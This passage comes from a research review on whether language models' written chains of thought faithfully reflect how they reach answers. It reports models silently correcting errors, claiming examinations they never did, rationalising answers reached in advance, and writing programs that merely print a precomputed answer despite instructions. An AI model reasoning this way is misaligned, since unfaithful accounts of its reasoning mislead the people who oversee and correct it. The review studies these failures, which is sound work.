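With α at 0.001, this barely changed Qwen3-4B's unfaithfulness on MATH, which was 19.7 percent instead of 19.8. Also deleting off-path steps from the training solutions lowered it to 18.3 percent. At the lowest learning rate, the combined method kept unfaithfulness at about 17 percent, its level before training, while accuracy still rose to about 78 percent.

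The graph and the model's behaviour agree best on off-path steps, which the graph marks as unconnected to the answer. Liu and colleagues removed these steps from finished chains and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, and the largest drop was 3.3 points. On average, the models could do without these steps, though some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

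### Which steps change the outcome

A step can depend on exactly the right premises and still make no difference to the answer. Du and colleagues measure that difference with a step's advantage, which is its effect on the probability of the chain's final answer. They estimate it from 50 continuations per step. Their main data are 1,800 solutions per model to 180 mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school to competition level.

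Fifty continuations is a small sample. If 25 out of 50 reach the answer before a step and 30 out of 50 after it, the difference could easily be chance. Comparing two such samples can reliably detect only a change of about 28 percentage points, and detecting a change of 10 points would take almost 400 continuations per step. The researchers therefore pool the data from neighbouring steps:

1. They assume that the probability stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, and a program looks for the jumps.
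2. They keep a jump only if there is at least a 95 percent chance that it exceeds 10 percentage points.
3. They discard it if they can't pin it to a single step.

By this standard, only 1.8 percent of steps in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions were consequential with thinking mode off, and the share was even lower with it on. These figures count clear, sudden changes, so they probably understate how many steps contributed something. In simulations, the method detected 96 percent of 30-point jumps in probability but only about half of 15-point jumps. When the probability rose evenly over ten steps, the method still credited a single step in 67 percent of cases.

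Consequential steps are also hard to identify from the text. The trained judges, or critics, had top picks that were mostly wrong in correct solutions, and the researchers also tested language models that had not been trained as judges. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which summarise how well a judge ranks the consequential steps above the rest. Random guessing would score about 0.02. Because the labels come from random samples, even ranking steps by their true advantages would score only about 0.5 to 0.6.

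The best untrained judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored one-ninth of that ceiling. The trained critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with right answers. Building the critic on a model with 27 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion hardly improved its score.

Even the critics' better result, on wrong solutions, may overstate their ability. The consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, and a critic can find that step without understanding the argument. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the key step in a correct solution. Neither shortcut helps much with correct solutions, where the critic has to recognise the step that made the solution work.

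These results don't test premise graphs directly, but they suggest that a graph could contain every premise of an answer and still omit what led the model to it. In correct solutions produced with thinking mode off, self-checks and expressions of uncertainty were the types of step most often consequential. The geometry chain's remark about the coordinates of point A is of this kind. It makes no claim that a verifier could check, so a method that keeps only checkable claims, such as Chen and colleagues', would probably leave it out of the graph.

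### Why a necessary step can have no advantage

A low advantage doesn't mean the model ignored a step, as Du and colleagues' example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression showed. Advantage compares the step with what the model would probably have written anyway, which is usually the same step in other words. Changing the 12 in Mia's chain to 13 compares the original step with a different one, so the edit can change the answer even when the original step's advantage is zero.

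This affects how we should read another of the study's findings. Du and colleagues measured the share of solutions in which the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer at every point from the first step on. For Qwen3-1.7B, turning on thinking mode raised this share from 24 to 61 percent. With thinking mode off, the share rose from 25 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 39 percent for the 8-billion one. They conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

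Each continuation lets the model write out the rest of its reasoning before it answers. A high probability at the start therefore shows that the model will usually succeed if it can write a chain of reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the model already has the answer. Forcing the model to answer at once, as Boppana and colleagues did, tests this better.

Advantage is therefore most useful on problems that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A large advantage on these problems is good evidence that writing the step changed the outcome, but an advantage of zero is much harder to interpret.

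### Forcing a model off its usual path

By contrast, *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026) offers evidence that a model does depend on its stated reasoning. The researchers used graphs to select one chain of reasoning from many, then forbade the model to reason that way. The model did worse, which should not have happened if the chain had no effect on its answers.

They select the chain as follows:

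1. The model answers a question 20 times, in three to six steps each time, and labels each step with the earlier steps it depends on.
2. GPT-4o splits the steps into single facts and keeps the labels, and a program turns each chain into a graph.
3. The program compares every pair of graphs and gives them a similarity, based partly on their structure and wording and partly on whether their conclusions have similar meanings.
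4. It chooses the chain that is most like the others and whose facts appear most often in them.

If *C* is a chain's total similarity to the other 19, and *P* is the average share of the other chains that contain a close match for each of its facts (with conclusions counting double), the score is:

$$\text{score}=0.8\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}}+0.2\,P$$

The researchers call the winning chain the medoid, a statistical term for the most central member of a group. The score measures how typical a chain is, not whether its steps are valid. If the notebook's price were 4 dollars in most of the 20 chains, it would probably be 4 dollars in the medoid too.

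Typical chains seem to be sounder than some of the alternatives. Revalor and colleagues looked at questions that either the medoid or a majority vote over the 20 answers got right, but not both. A human reviewer and Gemini 3 Pro judged whether the supporting reasoning was logically sound. On average across models and datasets, it was sound for 79.5 percent of the medoid's wins and 57.6 percent of the majority vote's. The paper calls these wins "faithful", but the reviewers judged only whether the reasoning was valid. The medoid also lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 7.6 points on GSM8K and 9.0 on medical exam questions.

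For the main experiment, they showed each model the medoid in full and instructed it to find a completely different way to reason. "Faithfulness" here has another meaning, based on how early the model can answer. The researchers give the model the question and the first fact of a chain and ask for an answer, then add the second fact, and so on. If the chain has *n* facts, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when the model gives the correct answer after fact *i* and 0 when it doesn't, then:

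$$F=1-\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{n}$$

Suppose Mia's four steps count as four facts. If the model answers 3 only after the third and fourth facts, *F* is 0.5. If it answers 3 from the first fact onwards, *F* is 0, because it didn't need the rest of the chain.

On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, most of the alternative chains left accuracy unchanged. But faithfulness fell on 43.2 percent of data points for Llama 3.1 8B, 55.0 percent for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and 15.2 percent for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. For the two smaller models, gains in accuracy tended to come with losses in faithfulness. Revalor and colleagues conclude that the medoid is a "load-bearing path", and that models forced away from it often reach right answers through lucky guesses.

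The link between accuracy and faithfulness may come from the formula. Because *m*ᵢ counts only correct answers, a chain that leads the model to wrong answers gets a high *F*. For example, if the model follows the chain that starts with 4 × 3 = 14 and never answers 3, *F* is 1, the highest possible score. So when the medoid was wrong and an alternative chain is right, accuracy rises and *F* will usually fall. The same pattern would appear even if the new reasoning were perfectly good.

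It doesn't explain why faithfulness fell when accuracy stayed the same. In those cases, the models could answer correctly earlier in the alternative chain than in the medoid, which suggests that they depended less on the alternative. One possible reason is that the prompt had already shown them a complete solution. A model could take the answer from that solution and write a different argument to fit it, and such a chain might well reveal the answer sooner.

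The paper also reports drops in accuracy on a narrower set of questions, those that the medoid got right and the majority vote got wrong. New chains would probably do worse than the medoid on these questions even without a ban, because the medoid's accuracy on them is 100 percent by selection, while the most common answer among the original chains was wrong.

Revalor and colleagues checked their measure of faithfulness against a more direct one. They had another model rewrite one intermediate step at a time and counted the step as faithful if the answer changed. The two measures had similar correlations with how alike a model's 20 chains were. These correlations were mostly weak and negative, meaning that chains tended to be less faithful when they agreed more. The researchers attribute this to models repeating the same flawed shortcut. Easy questions could also explain it, since they produce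 similar chains and need few of the steps.

Of this work, the ablation comes closest to showing that the model depends on a path chosen from a graph, but the evidence is thin. The protocol has no control in which the model must avoid a different one of the 20 chains. If banning a less typical chain did as much damage, the damage would come from the ban itself rather than from losing the chosen path.

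## Whether answers follow the chain when the chain is wrong

Suppose the model writes 4 × 3 = 14 in step 1, but continues with 12 + 5 = 17 and 20 − 17 = 3, and answers 3 dollars. Using the 14 would have given 1 dollar. The answer is right, but the written steps can't fully explain how the model got it.

When a chain contains a false step, checking the steps also gives evidence about faithfulness. The verifier finds the false step, and the premise graph shows whether the answer depends on it. If the answer depends on that step but is still right, the model must have got it from somewhere other than the written chain.

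That doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled the answer. It may have corrected the 14 to 12 without writing the correction down, in which case steps 3 and 4 could be faithful. Or it may have written 14 by chance when its activations favoured 12, and later steps could still have drawn on those activations.

### Silent corrections

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for silent corrections in the ordinary output of five models without thinking modes, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Silent corrections were rare among solutions with right answers, appearing in at most 0.12 percent of them on GSM8K's grade-school problems and in 0.2 to 2.1 percent on MATH and on the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU.

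In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o used *y* for the number in the basket and wrote *y* = 2 × *y*, which is true only if *y* is zero. Two steps later it wrote *y* = 2 × 70 = 140, and it then reached the right answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the cases they found to memorisation, since the models had probably seen the problems in training. They show that Gemini 2.0 Pro could recite a length from an old competition problem. This is evidence that models memorise some problems, but not evidence that recall explains these particular answers. The banana equation looks at least as much like a slip in notation as like recall.

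*Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports much higher rates of mismatch between chain and answer, based on a manual check of 50 chains per dataset. Two sets of logic problems had 7 and 17 mismatches, mostly wrong chains with right answers. Logic puzzles often have only two or three possible answers, so a wrong chain can easily reach the right one by luck.

### Illogical shortcuts on hard mathematics

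Lucky guesses are less likely on problems from the Putnam competition, a very difficult mathematics exam for undergraduates. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on 215 of these problems, chosen because their answers are hard to guess:

1. They kept only the solutions with right answers.
2. A model identified the steps that lead to the answer.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps. These included whether a step makes an obviously invalid deduction that helps the model reach its answer, and whether the chain ever admits it.
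4. A researcher reviewed the solutions with flagged steps.

In one problem, the task is to find all positive integers *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is right, but the chain contains no such examination.

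These are the published shares of right answers that came with at least one such shortcut:

| Developer | Model without thinking | Share (%) | Thinking model | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.8 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 3.7 | DeepSeek R1 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B | 8.7 | QwQ 32B Preview | 2.4 |

The last row seems to contain a mistake. The paper counts ten confirmed cases for Qwen 72B and one for QwQ, but the published shares match only if we divide each count by the other model's number of right answers. With the correct totals, Qwen 72B's share would be 20 to 24 percent and QwQ's about 1 percent, so the gap between thinking and non-thinking models would be wider. All the counts are small, and the largest is 13.

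The shortcuts also appeared on problems from the 2024 exam, which came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended, so recall doesn't explain all of them. In a separate chat, Claude flagged 17 of its 21 confirmed bad steps as illogical, compared with about 7 percent of its other steps. It could therefore recognise most of the flaws when asked, but this doesn't show that it noticed them while writing.

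Guessing is a more plausible explanation than the paper allows. The researchers had Claude solve the affected problems again, producing 26 new solutions. Only 5 of the 17 solutions with a shortcut reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without one. If Claude had known the answers and used the shortcuts to cover a missing proof, the shortcuts should have done little harm. Claude may instead have generalised from one failed case, and been right often enough for the first stage of the method to pick out its lucky guesses. The chain would then be a fairly accurate record of a bad argument, apart from the claim to have examined the constraints.

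The study did not test newer models for shortcuts. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only as a second judge, which flagged shortcuts in 10 to 43 percent of right answers, depending on the model that wrote them. Thinking models again did better, but the absolute rates clearly depend on the judge. The closest evidence for newer models is Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, in which the argument failed in 2 of 154 solutions with right answers. That study used different problems and a different method of checking, so the lower rate may not be due to better models.

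### Invalid chains after training

Training can make right answers and valid chains diverge. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* gives these results for its very small model on GSM8K:

| Reward | Right answers (%) | Valid chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |
| Final answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| 90 percent steps, 10 percent answer | 61.1 | 60 |

The model rewarded only for its steps had the most correct answers but the fewest valid chains. The low number of valid chains contradicts the claim about this model in the paper's abstract.

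The accuracy figures come from 1,319 problems and the validity figures from only 45, so the paper gives no direct rate of right answers with invalid chains. Only 22 percent of the first model's chains were valid, so if it also got 64 percent of the 45 problems right, at least 42 percent of its solutions had a right answer but an invalid chain. The true figure could be lower, because the 45 problems include a larger share of long ones. Each result comes from a single training run.

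Many of these chains may still contain the calculations that support the answer. The reward compared each calculation with a reference solution, whereas a single contradiction makes the whole chain invalid, even if it is in a step the answer doesn't depend on.

### Search records from the wrong maze

People can disagree about which reasoning steps are valid when the steps are written in ordinary language. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, the models wrote a trace in the format of A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores a maze cell by cell, giving priority to cells with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance left. A program replayed each trace and rejected it if it contained even one illegal move, such as entering a wall, or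 led to a different path from the one the model gave.

A model trained on correct traces for one type of maze solved 79.9 percent of new mazes of that type, and 97.7 percent of its correct paths came with valid traces. For a second type, with more open spaces and loops, the figures were 56.2 and 81.1 percent. So even models trained only on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid search.

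The researchers then shuffled the training traces, so that each maze came with its own correct path but another maze's search trace. A model trained this way solved 83.3 percent of the first type of maze, slightly more than a model trained on correct traces. A model trained without traces solved 10.0 percent. On the second type, shuffled traces raised the share solved from 56.2 to 89.1 percent. None of the traces written by the models trained on shuffled traces was valid.

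The traces must have helped in some way other than by recording a search of the right maze. One possible explanation, from *State over Tokens*, is that the text a model writes before it answers carries the state of a computation, which need not match what the words mean to a reader. The consistency of the training data also seems to matter, since in a smaller experiment, shuffling a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but shuffling most of them raised it again.

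These results show that a model can benefit from writing steps whose content is irrelevant, but not that models usually work this way. In the shuffled data, the content of a trace didn't help predict the answer, whereas most written arguments in ordinary training data are relevant to their conclusions. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results with a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, but they too fine-tuned it on shuffled traces.

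Further training with reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of the second maze type from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but lowered the share of its correct paths that had valid traces from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. For the first type, accuracy also rose, but trace validity stayed at about 98 percent.

### Editing a model's own checklist

Some systems have a model fill in a structure, such as a marking checklist, before it decides. This is appealing because a teacher could correct one item and the grade would change accordingly. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Breaking the Chain*, using 12 models and tasks where a fixed rule turns the structure into an answer. In the chemistry task, the model marks six to eight statements about a student's work as true or false and adds up their weights to get a score. The researchers then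 edited the structure and asked for the answer again.

The table shows how often the answer matched the structure, averaged over the 12 models from the paper's results:

| Task | Structure | Matches the model's own structure (%) | Matches the edited structure (%) | Matches both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade chemistry answers | Checklist | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Check factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70 | 55 | 46 |
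| Check statements about a table | Database query | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Predict a program's output | Values at each step | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Somov and colleagues compare the first and last columns of figures and conclude that models look consistent with their structures until someone edits the structures. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the last column requires the model to succeed twice. A model that always worked from the checklist but added it up correctly only 80 percent of the time would score 80 in the first column and about 64 in the last. Comparing the first two columns is fairer. The edits made little difference to chemistry grading, and answers about tables matched the edited structures more often than the original ones. On the other two tasks, the match rate fell by about 15 points.

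Some results differ sharply from the averages. On the programming task, the answers of Qwen3-235B, the largest model, matched its own structure 74 percent of the time and the edited one only 17 percent. The program and its input remained in the prompt, so the model could still work out the true output. It may have silently corrected the planted error, which helps accuracy but makes the model harder to steer by editing its steps.

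Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. Most of the problem disappeared when the model could pass its structure to an external tool that computed the answer, so part of the problem may have been that models misapplied the rule. But the tool also stops the model from answering by another route, so this result can't separate the two explanations.

Models may follow a structure less when they can do the task without it. Without first writing a structure, they were 82 percent accurate at checking factual claims but only 27 percent accurate at grading chemistry answers. In chemistry, where the score depends on adding up the checklist items, the strongest models followed the edited checklist about as often as their own.

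### Planted errors on easy and hard problems

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, examined the effect of difficulty more directly. In an earlier experiment by Lanham and colleagues, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models sometimes still reached right answers after planted errors. Jia and Mu took chains with right answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The change was either a wrong number or operation, or a misleading statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

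The table shows each model's normal accuracy and how often a planted error led to a wrong answer, both in percent. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy | Wrong after error | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Wrong after error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: accuracy | Wrong after error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 | 38.5 | 5.1 |
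| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 | 20.2 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through more often on benchmarks that were harder for the model. The size of the effect is less certain. Two people labelled a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that errors carried through in none of the GSM8K cases, 15 percent of the MMLU cases and 24 percent of the BIG-Bench Hard cases. The paper's own labels gave 44 percent for BIG-Bench Hard, partly because the automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong.

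Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because every subject uses the same question format. Gemma's rate ranged from 7.5 percent on high-school psychology to 53.7 percent on global facts. But global-facts questions mostly test recall, and a model that doesn't know a fact may accept a confident statement about it, which is different from relying on its own reasoning.

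In the paper's statistical model, difficulty also accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation, and the kind of error for 0.8 percent. But the kind of error still matters. On BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems, changed numbers and operations led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for misleading statements.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a reasoning model, is an exception to the pattern. Although all three benchmarks were hard for it, it seldom followed a planted error. Its chains would be misleading if it ignored the errors silently instead of correcting them where a reader could see. It is unclear which was more common, because the classification of recoveries as silent or open depended on the judge's instructions. For Gemma, the share classified as silent ranged from 4 to 89 percent when the judge was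 given different prompts for the same continuations.

### Errors early and late in the chain

Planted errors had more effect near the start of the chain. Across the three benchmarks, Gemma gave a wrong answer 33.5 percent of the time when the error was a quarter of the way through, and 22.5 percent when it was three quarters of the way through. An early error has more steps to spread through before the answer.

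Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe a different pattern, in which a step's influence peaks late in the chain and then declines. They also corrupt one step and delete the rest, but they measure the model's confidence in the answer at once, without letting it continue. Let *m* be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the strongest alternative, divided by the typical spread of its scores. The influence of a step, which they call normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), is:

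$$\mathrm{NLDD}=\frac{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}\times 100$$

If corrupting a step lowers the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If corrupting the step raises it to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model has become more confident in the right answer.

The two studies' results for Gemma 2 9B can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In Jia and Mu's study, planted errors almost never led the model to a wrong answer on GSM8K, but in Ye and colleagues' study they cut its margin by 61.5 percent. With step 1 of Mia's chain corrupted and the later steps deleted, a model that must answer immediately has little to go on, whereas a model that can keep writing can work out the 12 again. Some of the lost confidence may also come from the deletion. If the clean chain keeps its later steps, as the description of the method suggests, it may already state the answer, while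 the corrupted chain stops before reaching it.

Ye and colleagues place the peak, which they call the reasoning horizon, at 70 to 85 percent of the chain's length and suggest that models could do without the steps after it. Their results for three models on three tasks fit this loosely, with only three of the nine peaks in that range. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, the peak for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder came at the last step, so there was no later decline to measure. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a late step may show little influence because the earlier steps were already enough.

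Gemma's result on PrOntoQA is the most surprising. The model was right 99 percent of the time, and corrupting a step made it more confident in the right answer, with an average NLDD of −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had worked out the answer in advance and that the chain was a rationalisation. The result is hard to reconcile with Gemma relying on those steps. But one of their corruptions replaces "every" with "no", and the answers are "true" or "false". A negative word could push the model towards "false" regardless of the argument, which would raise its confidence in the right answer whenever that answer was "false".

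### Do hard problems make chains faithful?

Gemma and Llama both followed chains with planted errors more often on problems that were harder for them, which supports part of the case for trusting chains on hard problems.

An answer can follow the chain even if the chain doesn't accurately describe how the model reached that answer. Jia and Mu say they measured only the chain's effect on the answer, not whether the chain reflects the model's internal computation. The models given shuffled mazes, for example, needed to write something to do well, but what they wrote described a different maze.

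Right answers with bad steps can also become more common as problems get harder. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training data, accuracy fell to 16.2 percent, and only 51.8 percent of the correct paths came with valid traces, compared with 93.2 percent on the easiest mazes. Part of the drop in valid traces is due to length, since a longer trace has more chances to contain an illegal move. A model may also be more likely to guess when it can't prove a Putnam result than when it is doing grade-school arithmetic.

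Whether a problem is hard also depends on the model and its training. Qwen3-235B may be able to work out a program whatever the trace contains, even if a small model can trace that program only line by line. DeepSeek-R1-Distill resisted planted errors even on problems it usually got wrong. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that a chain the model needs probably contributed to its answer, though the chain may be incomplete, like those in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid diagnoses.

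## Methods that test support and use together

A verifier tests whether the text supports a step, and an intervention tests whether the model used the step. Researchers have tried three ways of combining these tests. Some work out which facts the model relied on and check the step against only those facts. Others have a program compute the answer from what the model wrote, and others look for signs of unfaithfulness in the model's internal computation.

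### Checking a step against the facts the model used

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, take the first approach, for questions that come with a supplied text. Their method has three stages:

1. It translates the facts in the text, and each step of the chain, into simple logical statements.
2. It estimates which facts the model relied on when it wrote each step. This is counterfactual attribution, which compares what a model does with and without a fact.
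3. It checks each step with an SMT solver combined with a language-model judge.

Each step gets three scores, which the method combines into one score for faithfulness:

- **Groundedness:** the full text supports the step.
- **Validity:** the facts the model relied on support the step.
- **Utility:** the step helps to reach the final answer.

"Validity" has an unusual meaning here, since the usual definitions that Lee and Hockenmaier describe don't depend on what the model used.

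Let *C* be all the facts in the text, *R* the ones the model relied on, and *s* the step. If a solver alone decided, the first two scores would test these conditions:

$$\text{groundedness: } C\models s\qquad\qquad \text{validity: } R\models s\qquad (R\subseteq C)$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Adding facts never undoes an entailment, so a step that passes the second test must also pass the first. The interesting steps are those that pass only the first.

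For example, suppose a question asks whether a spoon would complete an electric circuit, and the model writes "The spoon conducts electricity." The table lists the text's four facts and, for each, an invented probability that the model writes that step when the fact is missing. With all four facts, the probability is 0.95.

| Fact removed | Probability of the step |
|---|---|
| 1. The spoon is made of copper. | 0.20 |
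| 2. Copper is a metal. | 0.94 |
| 3. All metals conduct electricity. | 0.93 |
| 4. The spoon is 15 centimetres long. | 0.95 |

Only fact 1 makes much difference, so the model seems to have relied on it alone. The step is grounded because facts 1 to 3 together entail it. But the step is not valid in this sense, because fact 1 alone does not entail it. Fact 1 does not rule out a copper spoon that fails to conduct. The step still has utility because it leads to the answer "yes".

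The likely explanation is that the model already knew that copper conducts. Feng and colleagues' VeriCoT would probably pass the step, because the source text supports it. If someone changed fact 3 to say that no metal conducts electricity, a reader who thought the model was working from the text would expect the answer to change, but this model might well still answer "yes".

The verdict depends partly on whether a solver or a language-model judge checks the step. Given only fact 1, a solver would reject the step, while a language-model judge might fill in that copper conducts and accept it. The attribution can also be wrong. If the text also stated that copper conducts electricity, removing either that sentence or fact 3 alone might change nothing, even if the model had used one of them. Deletion tests on reasoning steps have the same weakness.

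The combined score also mixes faithfulness with correctness. A faithful chain that starts with 4 × 3 = 14 should score badly on both groundedness and validity, because nothing in the problem supports the 14.

Pramanik and colleagues tested NSF-CoT on OpenBookQA and QASC, two school-science question sets, and on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. According to the abstract, NSF-CoT consistently outperformed causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring on all three. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't identify the ground truth for faithfulness, so the claim is hard to assess. If the ground truth was people's judgments of the text, the result would mean that NSF-CoT's assessments agree with those judgments. If it was the effect of removing a fact, the comparison would favour NSF-CoT, which already uses that kind of test.

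### Where labels for faithfulness come from

Most labels come from people or models reading the chain. Shen and colleagues told FaithCoT-Bench's annotators that gaps, contradictions and missing steps were examples of unfaithfulness, but a chain can contain these even if the model used every word of it. The annotators could also answer "uncertain".

*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that gives this task to a language model. The judging model must decide whether each sentence "accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning step", but it receives only the question, the correct answer, the predicted answer and the chain. It too can answer "uncertain", which is arguably the right answer for most steps.

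Some faithfulness labels actually measure correctness. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) presents ARGOS, a method in which a language model adds missing commonsense facts to a problem for a solver. Among correct answers, the reasoning was manually rated faithful 85 percent of the time for ARGOS and 72 percent for ordinary reasoning chains from the same model. When the solver had produced the answer, the reasoning counted as faithful if none of the added statements was false. This criterion doesn't show why the model added those statements.

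Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create the ground truth instead. They edit facts stored in a model and use the edited model to produce pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. If an edit made a model treat copper as an insulator, "the bulb stays dark because copper doesn't conduct" would be a false but faithful explanation. This method separates faithfulness from correctness more clearly than a reader can, provided the edit changes how the model reaches its answer and not only what it says about the edited fact.

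### Letting a program compute the answer

The second approach makes the written reasoning produce the answer by design. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes as having two stages. First, a language model translates the problem into a formal language. Then a solver works out the answer from the translation. For Mia's problem, the model might write this program:

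```
pens = 4 * 3
total = pens + 5
change = 20 - total
print(change)
```

A computer runs the program and prints 3. If we change the 5 to a 6, it prints 2. The model never gives an answer of its own, so there is no need to test whether the answer depends on the program.

But the program doesn't show why the model wrote it. With "Answer key: 4" in the prompt, a model could write `total = pens + 4`, which makes the program print 4. The answer would come from the program, but the model would have written that program because of the key.

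*Logic-LM* (2023), an early system of this kind for logic problems, describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is about whether the translation is accurate. The solver derives its answer from the translation even when the translation is wrong, and a model can write a correct translation after working out the answer some other way.

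### Solving the problem before writing the program

Modern reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they write the program, so researchers can look there for signs that the model already had an answer. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B at scheduling, itinerary, logic-grid and block-stacking problems. In the prompts, the researchers told the models to leave the solving to the program.

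The models often solved the problem first anyway. In 85 percent of the chains, the model tried out or ruled out values, which the program was supposed to do, and in 77 percent those passages contained a complete answer. A language model applied the labels and agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

Most programs then worked out the answer again. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the chain:

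- 47 printed an answer that they didn't compute, like a program for Mia's problem that consisted only of `print(3)`.
- 88 computed an answer but had some of the chain's decisions written into them.
- 28 searched for an answer in an order, or with a preference, that led them to the one in the chain.

When the answer in the chain was wrong, none of the 19 programs that only printed it was right, compared with 32 percent of the 84 programs that searched independently. Programs of all kinds were right at least 93 percent of the time when the chain's answer was right, so checking only the output would not reveal which ones had computed anything.

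The earlier answer may still have influenced a program that searches independently. Of those 84 programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the chain. The model may have misread the problem once and carried the misreading into both the chain and the program, or the labels may have missed subtler copying.

Amonkar and colleagues removed 97 percent of the early solving, without lowering accuracy, by replacing the problem's values with placeholders and giving the program the real values only when it ran. Warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter. In Mia's case, the model would see letters instead of the prices, the number of pens and the value of the banknote, and would have to write a formula for the change. It couldn't work out the answer 3 first and then fit the formula to it, because it wouldn't have the figures.

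This rules out one kind of rationalisation much more firmly than reading the program does. It doesn't explain why the model chose that formula, which it might have recalled from a similar exercise or taken from a hint about the method. The model could also still see an answer key left in the prompt unless the researchers replaced that too. The approach works only for problems whose values can be separated from their wording, which is easy for a shopping bill but hard for a question about law or medicine.

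### Writing a graph that can run

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the chain with a graph that a computer can execute. In the graph for Mia's problem, some nodes would hold the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 20, and others would multiply, add and subtract. The value of the last node is the answer.

The researchers trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, first on example graphs and then with reinforcement learning. On arithmetic problems, they rewarded graphs for having the right format, a correct result, and intermediate values that matched those in a reference graph. The reward for matching intermediate values discourages graphs that reach the right number by a shortcut.

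Senatorov and colleagues also changed the problems in GSM8K so that recall would not help. In each problem, the prompt redefined the signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as new operations. The steps kept their structure but led to a different answer. On this version, the graph-trained models averaged 35 percent accuracy, compared with 24 percent for the same models trained on ordinary chains. On MATH, however, the graph-trained models averaged 19 percent, compared with 61 percent for models given reinforcement learning without graphs. The researchers point out that models may have memorised much of MATH. A format made of numbers and operations also seems a poor fit for many of its problems.

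To test faithfulness, the researchers had the models write an answer after the graph and compared it with the result of running the graph. They report that the trained models tended to derive their answers from the graphs. Agreement between the two answers is weak evidence of this, because the training rewarded agreement directly, and a model could earn the reward by choosing an answer first and then writing a graph to match. The researchers also intervened on the graph, which is a better test. In practice, a user could ignore the model's own answer and use the result of running the graph, as the main experiments did.

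In *FLARE*, Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues drop the external solver because they consider it poorly suited to ambiguous questions. Their model writes a logic program and then simulates running it. This makes the method more flexible but removes the guarantee that the answer comes from the program, because the same model writes both the program and the record of its execution.

### Predicting mistakes from the model's internal computation

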